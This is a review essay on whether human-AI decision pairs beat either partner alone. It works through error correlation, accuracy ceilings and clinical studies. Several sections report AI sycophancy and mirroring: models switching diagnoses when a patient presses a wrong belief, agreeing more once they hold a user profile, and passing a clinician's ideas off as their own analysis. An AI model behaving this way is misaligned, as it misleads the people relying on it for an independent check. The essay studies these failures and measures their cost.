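# Does human-AI complementarity survive when the assistant adopts the user's own biases?

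## What complementarity means and how an AI comes to share a user's errors

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system deciding together are more accurate than either alone. Researchers look for it in tasks with checkable answers, such as medical diagnosis, fact-checking and forecasting. It arises mainly because people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. But many AI systems shift their answers toward what the user seems to believe, and may then repeat the user's mistakes.

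A patient with known epilepsy collapses and arrives at a hospital. The doctor knows the history and suspects a seizure, but the electrocardiogram shows complete heart block, in which electrical signals no longer pass from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. This points to a faint caused by a heart problem. When asking a language model for a second opinion, the doctor can paste in only the case notes or add that this looks like a seizure. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements with practising physicians. An AI is *unexposed* if it answers from the case alone, and *exposed* if the user's opinion is in its context, the text the model reads before it answers. Either AI may get the heart-block case wrong, but only the exposed one can do so because of the doctor's error.

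### Two baselines

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of complementarity. Researchers measure the error of the human alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same set of cases with known answers. The pair achieves complementarity if its error is strictly lower than both of the others.

Outperforming the human alone is a much weaker result than outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone. Suppose that a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI 90%, and the doctor with the AI's help 80%. The doctor has benefited, but patients would have done better with the AI's diagnosis alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, calls the weaker result *human augmentation* and the stronger one *human-AI synergy*, and notes that many studies look only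 for augmentation.

That habit has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons between assisted and unassisted people from 420 papers on generative AI. Assisted people did better by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. These 171 may not represent the rest, since researchers who measure the AI alone may study different tasks. But without that measurement, more than nine in ten of the comparisons can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone.

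The missing baseline matters particularly for an assistant that leans toward the user's views. If the assistant is still somewhat more accurate than the user, the user improves, and the result looks like a success in a study with only the human baseline. Such a study doesn't show how much accuracy the AI lost by leaning.

Some combinations pass both tests. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI and a pool of online raters checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's language model, for factual accuracy. The AI alone was right on 87.7% and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and sent the remaining sentences to people, who saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. Accuracy rose to 91.3%. The AI had formed its verdicts without seeing any human ratings, so people's mistakes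 could not affect them.

### Mistakes on the same cases

The separate accuracy figures for a human and an AI do not show how much the two can gain from working together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes two hypothetical diagnostic models, each 90% accurate. One fails exactly where clinicians fail, and the other catches cases that clinicians miss. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy could not tell them apart, although the first would be nearly useless as a second reader.

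*Error correlation* captures this difference by measuring, on a scale from -1 to 1, how strongly the human's and the AI's mistakes fall on the same cases. A value near 1 means the partners go wrong together, zero means one partner's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and a negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise finds, in a theoretical analysis, that good predictions from both partners do not guarantee a joint gain, and that whether one appears depends largely on the structure of their errors.

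*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares panels of three unassisted people with an AI on 3,957 items. Their accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for the panels and 65.3% for the AI, but the panels were right on 12.7% of all items while the AI was wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either partner had it would therefore give 78.0% accuracy, which is the pair's *ceiling*. No real team always knows which partner is right, so the ceiling shows how much accuracy is possible in principle, not what a team has achieved.

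In the heart-block case, an unexposed AI that answers "heart block" disagrees with the doctor, which gives the doctor a reason to look at the electrocardiogram again. If the exposed AI answers "seizure" to the same notes, both the AI and the doctor are wrong, and the doctor has no warning of the error.

### Three routes to shared errors

An AI can share its user's errors without knowing anything about that user, because both learned from the same sources. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and Amoei and colleagues point out that medical text may pass on the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), a study of models that extract social information from clinical notes, offers some evidence of this. The models tended to infer drug use from mentions of smoking or alcohol, which resembles documented biases among care providers, and the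 study traces those biases partly to how clinicians write their notes. Outside medicine, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 openly available models on everyday reasoning problems. Changing a single word or the framing of a problem affected the accuracy of people and models in similar ways.

The heart-block case also shows a mistake that a model can make on its own. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, where the case comes from, the model focuses on the history of epilepsy and overlooks the electrocardiogram without being influenced by a doctor's opinion. A model may therefore miss the heart block in both of the doctor's arrangements.

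Similar errors do not prove a common source, however, because some cases are simply hard. A person and an AI can misjudge the same ambiguous patient for unrelated reasons. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed together far more often than expected by chance. A theoretical paper from the year before had shown why we should expect such coincidences when some inputs are harder than others.

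The user's opinion can also influence the AI during the conversation. In *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), models acted as clinicians while a patient pressed an incorrect belief on them for three turns. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when the wrong disease closely resembled the right one. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these close-resemblance conversations but adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7%. In the other conversations where it changed its diagnosis, it moved to a third one, which is a fault but does not by itself make the model share the patient's error.

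Finally, the AI may get the user's opinion from memory. Chatbots increasingly store summaries of past conversations or a profile of the user, so the AI may have information about what a person thinks before they say anything about the case. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and compared answers with and without that material. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a memory profile of the user, overly agreeable personal advice rose by 45%; GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Political explanations reflected the user's outlook more closely only when the model could infer that outlook correctly. Neither task has an answer key, so the study could measure agreement but not how many errors the users and the models came to share.

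In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labelled in advance whether each user claim deserved agreement. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average across 14 models. The questions already contained the user's claim, so the profile made the models more likely to accept an opinion they had been given. Conversations with a different persona also raised inappropriate agreement, so part of the effect seems to come from social context in general, not from knowledge of the particular user.

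*Mirroring* occurs when access to a user's view shifts an AI's answer toward that view. The view may be stated in the conversation or stored in memory. Agreement that comes from shared sources is not mirroring, since the AI would give the same answer to a stranger. Withholding the doctor's suspicion or switching off memory can therefore prevent mirroring, but it doesn't correct a bias that the AI and the doctor both got from the same textbooks. To detect mirroring, a researcher has to give the AI the same case with and without the user's view and compare the answers. Agreement alone is poor evidence of mirroring, because the AI and the user may both be right.

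### Sycophancy and mirroring

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of what is correct. Definitions differ on which cases count. Jain, Park and colleagues treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring, which can extend to the user's self-image and worldview. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so endorsing a valid claim does not qualify.

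Sycophancy often causes mirroring, but either can occur without the other. A model may praise the doctor's careful thinking and still answer "heart block". It may also move toward "seizure" without flattering the doctor, because an experienced doctor's suspicion is evidence about the patient. Taking that suspicion into account may make the AI more accurate when judged alone, but it also makes the AI's answer less useful as a check on the doctor, who already had that suspicion.

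*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can adopt a clinician's ideas without openly agreeing with them. In what the paper calls *content steering*, a clinician's proposed diagnoses or tests reappear in the model's later output as though the model had reached them independently. Doctors can discount flattery, but it is much harder for them to discount their own ideas when these are presented as the model's analysis.

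### What the AI needs to know

The case for independence applies to the user's conclusions, such as "I think this was a seizure." The AI still needs the facts the user has observed. If the doctor felt a very slow pulse at the bedside and has not yet written it down, an AI without that fact will reason from an incomplete case.

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) lists differences in available information as one possible source of complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how valuable such differences can be. In one of its examples, doctors may treat a very rare disease only if its probability is above a threshold. The AI draws on laboratory results and large numbers of past records, and the clinician draws on bedside observations. Neither source alone makes the diagnosis probable enough to justify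 treatment, so each has little value by itself, but combining them can be very valuable.

Passing facts to the AI raises the *evidence overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that the user already had. If a doctor tells the AI about a patient's slow pulse and then takes its agreement as separate confirmation, the doctor counts the pulse twice. But the AI still draws its own inference from the pulse, and that inference can differ from the doctor's.

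The line between facts and conclusions is not always clear. A note that describes the patient as "post-ictal", the medical term for the state after a seizure, already contains the diagnosis. A doctor who is convinced of a seizure may also record the patient's epilepsy in detail and the electrocardiogram in a few words. An AI that reads only these notes still receives some of the doctor's opinion, even though it is never explicitly given the doctor's conclusion.

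Lopez and colleagues isolated the effect of a clinician's conclusions by keeping the case description the same and adding only the clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. When an expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, all 21 model configurations included that diagnosis more often. When the list omitted it, 14 of the 21 did significantly worse than they had alone. Human input can thus correct an AI's error as well as cause one, as *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) also points out. The two effects do not matter equally to the pair, because a doctor already has any correct diagnosis that the model merely repeats from the list, but the pair loses a correct diagnosis if the model drops one the doctor lacked. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether the gains they measured came from repeating the clinician's list or from better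 reasoning.

### The objection that complementarity is only a score

Ferrario and colleagues defend complementarity but begin with the objections to it. Researchers can establish it only after the fact, once they know the right answers for a particular set of cases. A doctor seeing a patient doesn't yet know the right answer, and can't use the score to decide whether to trust the AI this time. Complementarity may also disappear when the model is updated or the patients change. It is purely relative, so two very poor diagnosticians achieve it if they are slightly less poor together. An average gain can also hide losses in a subgroup of patients, or take more of the doctor's time than it is worth.

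Their reply draws on reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. They apply the idea to the pair as a whole, meaning a kind of user and a given AI working under a fixed procedure. A history of complementarity is evidence that this process is reliable, and a patient or a regulator can use it even though nobody can compute the score for today's case. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, since no pair can beat a perfect AI and a user who defers to one will do very well. It is not sufficient either. In one example, a mathematics student checks a free chatbot's solutions against textbooks, and the two regularly correct each other. A classmate has some reason to trust the result, but much less than a patient has to trust a dermatologist whose clinic audits its doctors, its AI and the two together.

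The reply offers no help with the single case, and it makes complementarity one indicator among several, alongside validation, training and monitoring. But it does establish that a track record is evidence about a procedure. A hospital that built its record with an AI that read only the case notes cannot assume that the record still holds once doctors start typing in their suspicions first, or the vendor switches on memory.

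## How shared errors limit joint accuracy

When a person and an AI both answer a yes/no question, both may be right, both may be wrong, only the person may be right, or only the AI may be right. How often each outcome occurs limits how accurate the two can be together and shows what they lose when the AI begins to repeat the user's answers.

### Four outcomes and a ceiling

Suppose that a doctor has to decide, for many patients who have collapsed, whether a heart problem was the cause. The doctor is right about 75% of them, and an unexposed AI is right about 80%. If their errors are independent, the AI does equally well on the patients the doctor gets right and on those the doctor gets wrong:

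| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| Doctor wrong | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The two disagree about 35% of patients and are both wrong about 5%, so the pair's ceiling is 95%.

In practice, errors often overlap. If eH is the doctor's error rate, eA the AI's error rate and r the error correlation, then

P(both wrong) = eH·eA + r·√(eH(1 − eH)·eA(1 − eA))

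and the ceiling is 1 − P(both wrong). The product eH·eA is the share of joint mistakes that chance alone would produce, and the rest of the formula adds the joint mistakes that come from the correlation. For this doctor and this AI the square root is 0.173. Each increase of 0.1 in the correlation therefore lowers the ceiling by 1.7 points, even if both partners remain as accurate as before.

Shared errors can substantially lower the ceiling on joint accuracy in real data. For the panels and the AI that Shi and colleagues compared, the ceiling was 78%, but it would have been 87% if the errors had been independent. The gap corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.4.

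The ceiling on joint accuracy can also fall while average accuracy hardly changes. Shi and colleagues asked other raters to choose from up to three AI-written answers. Panels of these raters were right on 61.7% of items, almost the same as the unassisted panels. But on the items that the AI alone got wrong, they were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the unassisted panels, which lowers the ceiling to about 72%. The researchers could not show that they had assigned raters at random, so part of the difference may come from who took part.

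### Choosing between the answers

The doctor doesn't know in advance who is right. Let q be the chance that the pair settles on the right answer when the two disagree. Then

joint accuracy = P(both right) + q·P(disagree)

provided that the doctor accepts every answer on which they agree. With q = 0.7, the pair is right about 60% + 0.7 × 35% = 84.5% of patients. That is 4.5 points better than the AI alone. The most the pair could gain over the AI is 15 points, since the doctor is right and the AI wrong about 15% of patients, so it captures 30% of the available gain.

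The doctor can't achieve such a gain by following the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of which of them is right. Joint accuracy would then be between 75% and 80%, reaching 80% only if the doctor always followed the AI (q = 0.57). To do better, the doctor has to side with the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured this ability in people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again with a language model's help. In the 1,395 cases where either the person's first answer or the AI was right, but not both, they added two rates: how often people kept their own right answer, and how often they adopted a right answer from the AI. The rates would sum to 1 for people who could not tell who was right, but the actual sum was 1.47. A doctor who resolves 70% of both kinds of disagreement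 correctly has a sum of 1.4, so q = 0.7 is a reasonable value for the example. The measurement is somewhat rough, because the researchers judged the AI right or wrong by how it usually did on the question when working alone, not by what it told the person.

In a separate dataset, where people received the AI's advice but could not talk to it, Riedl and Weidmann found that people captured only 21–38% of the gain that perfect selection would have given.

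Better information about the AI's reliability can raise q. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which every AI was 66% accurate, but the AIs differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When an AI's confidence separated the answers better, joint accuracy exceeded that of the participant or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate, by a larger margin.

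Even a perfectly rational doctor would fall well short of the 95% ceiling, because the evidence is noisy. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model each partner as holding a set of cues that point imperfectly toward the truth. An ideal decision maker weighs the evidence from both partners by its strength. With partners who are 75% and 80% accurate and share no cues, the model gives an ideal joint accuracy of 86%, or q = 0.74. The doctor with q = 0.7, who reaches 84.5%, is therefore already close to the best possible result, and even an ideal decision maker could not close most of the remaining gap to 95%.

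### An AI that copies the user

Now suppose the doctor suggests an answer to the AI before it responds. In the simplest model, the AI gives the doctor's answer in a fixed share of cases, the *mirroring rate*, and its own answer in the rest. This rate is the same whether the doctor is right or wrong.

At a mirroring rate of 50%, the AI is 75% accurate in the copied half and 80% accurate in the other half, so its overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, to 77.5%. But both partners are now wrong about 15% of patients instead of 5%, because the AI repeats all of the doctor's mistakes in the copied half. The ceiling drops to 85%, disagreements halve to 17.5%, and the error correlation rises from zero to about 0.52. With q still at 0.7, the pair is right about 79.75% of patients, slightly less often than the unexposed AI alone.

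The pair is still more accurate than either the doctor (75%) or the exposed AI (77.5%). Researchers who tested the AI only in its exposed form would therefore report complementarity. They would also have to test the unexposed AI to see that the hospital could have done better by ignoring the doctor altogether.

The decline follows a simple rule. Whenever the AI copies the doctor, the pair's answer is just the doctor's answer, so for a mirroring rate m,

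joint accuracy = m × 75% + (1 − m) × 84.5%

Working with an unexposed AI raises the doctor's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and copying reduces that gain in proportion to the mirroring rate. Once the rate exceeds about 47%, the pair is less accurate than the unexposed AI alone. The ceiling, which is the pair's accuracy if the doctor always picks the correct answer when either one is correct, also falls linearly, from 95% without copying to 80% at a mirroring rate of 75%. Above that rate, even the ceiling is below the accuracy of the unexposed AI.

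The 75% figure is the share of patients about whom only the doctor is right (15%) divided by the share about whom only the AI is right (20%), both taken from the original table. The same calculation gives 82% for the panels and the AI in the data from Shi and colleagues. There is no such point when the person is the more accurate partner, because the ceiling can't fall below the person's own accuracy.

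All these figures depend on the doctor handling the remaining disagreements as well as before. They also leave out the possibility that the doctor may treat the AI's agreement as new evidence and become more confident in a mistake.

### Copying right answers and copying wrong ones

A real model may copy more readily when the user is right, for instance because the correct answer also fits the case notes. It may also copy more readily when the user is wrong, if the user's mistake is a tempting one. The consequences differ a great deal:

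| What the AI copies | AI alone | Error correlation | Disagreement | Ceiling | Pair at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0 | 35% | 95% | 84.5% |
| Half of all the doctor's answers | 77.5% | 0.52 | 17.5% | 85% | 79.75% |
| Half of the right answers only | 87.5% | 0.13 | 27.5% | 95% | 86.75% |
| Half of the wrong answers only | 70% | 0.38 | 25% | 85% | 77.5% |

The AI lowers the ceiling on joint accuracy when it copies the doctor's mistakes. Copying the doctor's right answers leaves the ceiling unchanged but still improves the pair's accuracy by 2.25 points, because the doctor then faces fewer disagreements that might lead them to abandon a right answer. The AI's own accuracy improves by 7.5 points, so testing the AI alone would greatly overstate the benefit to the pair.

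The table also shows why error correlation alone is a poor summary. An AI that copies only the doctor's wrong answers has a lower error correlation with the doctor (0.38) than one that copies half of all the doctor's answers (0.52). But the first AI and the doctor do worse together, because that AI has lost more accuracy.

A sensible AI would arguably treat the doctor's opinion as evidence and give it the right weight. If it knew the doctor's yes/no answer and how often the doctor is right, it would adopt the doctor's answer when its own evidence was weak and keep its own answer when that evidence was strong. In a calculation based on the model by Kong and colleagues, this would raise the AI's accuracy from 80% to about 84%, roughly what the pair achieved with the unexposed AI.

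But the improvement is uneven. The AI's error rate would fall from 20% to 7% on patients the doctor gets right, and rise from 20% to 43% on patients the doctor gets wrong. The ceiling on joint accuracy would drop from 95% to about 89%. The change may be worthwhile if the AI makes the final decision, but less so if the doctor does.

### When each partner corrects the other

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn the four outcomes into conditions that researchers can test. They record whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right and whether the final decision was right, which gives eight *reliance patterns*. Two conditions concern the disagreements:

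- *Human Correction* holds if the person is usually right when the final decision follows the person against the AI.
- *Algorithmic Correction* holds if the AI is usually right when the final decision follows the AI against the person.

If the pair always accepts an answer that both partners gave, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is the more accurate partner, Human Correction alone determines whether the pair achieves complementarity.

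The doctor with the unexposed AI meets both conditions. If q is 0.7 whether the doctor or the AI is right, the doctor overrules a wrong AI for 10.5% of patients and a right AI for 6%. The pair is therefore 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone.

The conditions can mislead in either direction when researchers apply them to an exposed AI. If the AI copies half of the doctor's right answers and none of the wrong ones, the doctor has fewer AI errors left to correct. The doctor overrules the AI when it is wrong for 5.25% of patients and when it is right for 6%, so Human Correction fails, even though the pair is more accurate than before. If the AI copies only wrong answers, the pair meets both conditions because its accuracy of 77.5% is higher than the doctor's 75% and the exposed AI's 70%, but it is still less accurate than the unexposed AI, at 80%. The conditions are mathematically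 correct, but the conclusions researchers draw from them about the effect of mirroring depend on which AI they use for comparison.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies. In each one, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. The published counts also allow the ceiling and q to be calculated:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Ceiling | q |
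|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 0.49 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 0.55 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 0.58 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 0.69 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 0.86 |

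Complementarity appeared only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and Algorithmic Correction held but Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the *dominance trap* and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

The counts from those four studies instead suggest that clinicians still overruled the AI, and did so too often. They stuck to a wrong diagnosis against correct AI advice 1,339 times, but gave up a right diagnosis for wrong AI advice only 169 times. In the MRI study, radiologists kept 202 of their 223 right diagnoses when the AI was wrong, but accepted only 46 of the 284 corrections it offered when it was right. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, overruling it lost more right answers than it saved.

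The MRI study also shows that independent errors do not guarantee that joint decisions will be more accurate than the AI alone. The error correlation between radiologists and AI was only about 0.04, and the ceiling on joint accuracy was 95%, but the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. In the colorectal study, the correlation was about 0.36 and the ceiling was lower, yet the final decisions were at least three percentage points more accurate than either partner alone. The comparison is imperfect because the MRI study used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real system.

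The X-ray result needs a further qualification because orthopaedists sometimes rejected a diagnosis that they and the AI had shared. On a yes/no question, rejecting a shared mistake gives the right answer, and the orthopaedists corrected 10 of the 14 shared mistakes this way. They also rejected 16 of the 177 shared right answers. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers such cases. It requires the gains from correction to outweigh any net loss from rejecting shared answers. The nine-point accuracy gain is large, but it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

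### A claimed limit on error correlation

All the calculations so far show a gradual loss as errors overlap. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that there is also a sharp limit, an error correlation above which no rule for combining two answers and two confidence ratings can achieve complementarity. For two equally accurate partners, they put this limit at roughly the partners' accuracy, so two partners who are each 80% accurate would need a correlation below about 0.8.

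In a test of the claim on pairs of people and image classifiers, pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 points over the better partner. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero. These results support the broad idea that overlapping errors leave less to gain, but they don't prove that pairs above the threshold can't gain, and the paper's formulas are inconsistent.

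The clearest problem is in the formula for the largest possible gain when errors are independent. The formula multiplies the lower of the two error rates by Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence carries no information, d is zero and Φ is 0.5, so two partners who are each 80% accurate would gain 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. But under the paper's baseline, a pair without useful confidence only reaches the average of the two accuracies, which here is 80%. By the same formula, two people guessing at random between two options would be right 75% of the time.

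The threshold formula has a similar fault. For two partners who are each 80% accurate, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only for partners whose accuracy is close to chance, but that leaves their figure of 0.8 without a derivation.

Kong and colleagues also assume normally distributed evidence but reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that an ideal combination is more accurate than either partner unless the AI's evidence contains all of the human's. For the doctor and the AI, ideal joint accuracy is 86.0% with no evidence overlap, 82.8% when the doctor has a quarter of the AI's evidence, and 80.6% when the doctor has half of it. At an overlap of about 64%, the AI has all of the doctor's evidence, and the combination is no more accurate than the AI alone.

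A real doctor would find it hard to achieve a gain of 0.6 points, so heavy overlap may rule out complementarity in practice even where it is mathematically possible. The ideal combination also requires knowing how good each partner is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* shows that the conditions for a guaranteed benefit become stricter when the user is unsure of the AI's quality.

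An older result is also evidence against a simple cutoff, because it shows that correlation alone does not determine whether a gain is possible. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied the correlation between the confidence scores of people and image classifiers, which is related to error correlation but not identical to it. In their model, a higher correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while it is below the ratio of the weaker partner's ability to the stronger partner's. Above that ratio, a higher correlation can help because an ideal combination can use the weaker partner's signal to cancel shared noise, though few people could do this by intuition.

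Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude conversations in which the partners reach an answer that neither had before. The ceiling also leaves out such answers, because it counts only those that at least one partner gave. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that these conversations can sometimes exceed the ceiling. In their statistical model, people who were especially good at working with AI scored about 7 points above it (95% interval 0.2 to 13.5) on questions that both the person and the AI would probably have missed alone. They found no comparable gain from one-way advice. On every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it.

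The ceiling therefore applies more reliably to written advice than to an extended conversation, which can produce new answers. But a conversation also gives the AI more chances to learn what the user thinks, which can make its own answer less independent.

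## What human-AI pairs achieve when the AI answers independently

How much a user loses when an AI mirrors their biases depends on what they could have achieved with an independent one. Researchers have studied pairs of people and independent AIs in two ways. In some studies, the person and the AI answer the same cases separately, and a formula combines their answers. The combined answers have often been better than either the person's or the AI's. In other studies, the person sees the AI's answer before deciding. People usually do better this way than they would alone, but on average they do worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone.

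### Merging image labels with a formula

In 2022, Steyvers and colleagues published a formula for merging human and machine answers. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, working separately from the people, labelled the same 4,800 images and gave every category a probability.

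The method has five steps:

1. It assumes that each partner has a hidden score for every category. The right category gets a higher score on average, and a more able partner separates right from wrong categories more clearly.
2. It allows the two partners' scores to rise and fall together. A correlation, ρ, measures how strongly they do.
3. It reads a network's scores from the probabilities the network reports. A person reports only one label and one confidence rating, so the method treats these as noisy signs of the person's scores.
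4. It uses images with known labels to estimate each partner's ability, the correlation and the way each partner expresses confidence.
5. For a new image, it calculates how probable each category is given both partners' answers, and picks the most probable one.

Suppose a person hesitantly labels a blurred animal a cat, while a network gives "dog" a probability of 90%. The formula will normally output "dog". If the person is confident and the network's probabilities are spread over several animals, the formula will normally output "cat".

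The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network. It was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. The mathematics shows what this difference is worth. Let a partner's strength be the average advantage of the right category's score, measured against the noise in the scores. Merging two equally strong partners multiplies that strength by

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

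At these correlations, a second person adds about 8% to the first person's strength, while an equally strong network adds about 20%.

The network's advantage disappears quickly if the network is much weaker than the person. When the weaker partner has a fraction k of the other's strength, the factor becomes √((1 + k² − 2kρ) / (1 − ρ²)). With k = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4, the network adds less than 1%, so the person would do better to ask another person.

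Steyvers and colleagues counted a mixed pair of one person and one network as a success only if it was more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks. That standard is harder to meet than beating one person and one network working alone. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs met it only in a fairly narrow range where the person and the network were about equally accurate.

On the most distorted images, merging only the people's and networks' labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both partners' confidence ratings and a correction for the categories each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. The networks' confidence helped more than the people's, probably because it covered all 16 categories.

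The same approach works with other kinds of AI if they supply probabilities. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts it to language models by using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, to calculate the probability the model assigns to each option.

### Merging diagnoses from physicians and language models

Diagnoses are harder to pool than image labels because a doctor can name any of thousands of diseases, and can name the same one in several ways. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on cases with agreed solutions. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave the same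 cases to five language models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. Each model listed its five most probable diagnoses without seeing the physicians' lists.

Software first matched every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so synonyms counted as the same disease. A diagnosis in place r on a physician's or model's list then received 1/r points, multiplied by a weight for that physician or model. The merged list ranked the diagnoses by total points.

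Suppose a physician lists a seizure first and heart block second, while a model lists heart block first and a seizure third. If the physician has a weight of 1 and the model a weight of 1.2, the seizure scores 1 + 1.2/3 = 1.4 and heart block scores 1/2 + 1.2 = 1.7, so heart block ranks first.

The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested the merged lists on the rest. A right answer increased a diagnostician's weight in proportion to the share of the group that had missed it. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

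Merging one physician's list with one model's gave better results than either list alone. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding a physician's list still improved every model's results. The weakest model gained the most and the strongest the least.

The gains came from physicians and models missing different diagnoses. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician listed it, most often in first place. So for every model, a physician could supply the missing answer in at least a tenth of all cases. When a physician had missed the diagnosis, the models listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

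When a physician and a model were both wrong, they tended to make different errors, and they were less likely to put the same disease first than they were overall. Two models were much more likely to share a wrong answer than a physician and a model were. Open-ended questions have an advantage here because wrong answers are spread over many diseases, while right answers add points to the same one. On a yes/no question, two partners who are both wrong always give the same answer.

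The improvement may be smaller in a clinic. An editorial board selects the platform's cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound on what hospitals could expect. No physician saw a merged list before making a decision, so the study shows how much useful information physicians and the AI provide together, but not whether a physician would act on it.

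### When a person has the last word

Most research on human-AI pairs has tested people who receive the AI's advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. The pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

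The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI. The meta-analysis illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%.

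One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's errors were independent of the AI's and that people accepted every answer on which they and the AI agreed. Under those assumptions, they resolved about 86% of disagreements correctly on the bird task and 60% on the hotel reviews, where they would have needed 69% to match the AI.

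The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations when they chose between fixed options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. In creative work a person can provide the idea and leave routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to show whether doing so helps.

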